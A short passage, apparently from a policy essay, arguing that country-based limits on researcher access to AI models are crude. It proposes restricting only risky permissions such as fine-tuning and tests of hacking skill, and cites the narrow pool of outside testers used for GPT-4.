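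Country limits are also a crude way to choose researchers, because they can exclude an allied government's specialists while admitting an American organisation with weaker security. They would also narrow the range of people looking for problems. According to Harrington and Vermeulen, OpenAI acknowledged that the outsiders who tested GPT-4 before release were mostly English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and Britain.

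A company that must follow a country limit could apply it only to the permissions that create the danger. It could restrict fine-tuning and tests of hacking skills to approved domestic organisations, and let researchers elsewhere use log-probabilities on ordinary text. If modular pretraining works at full scale, the company could also switch off the model's knowledge of sensitive subjects for some users. A country limit on a base model weaker than models anyone can already download would do almost nothing to prevent misuse.
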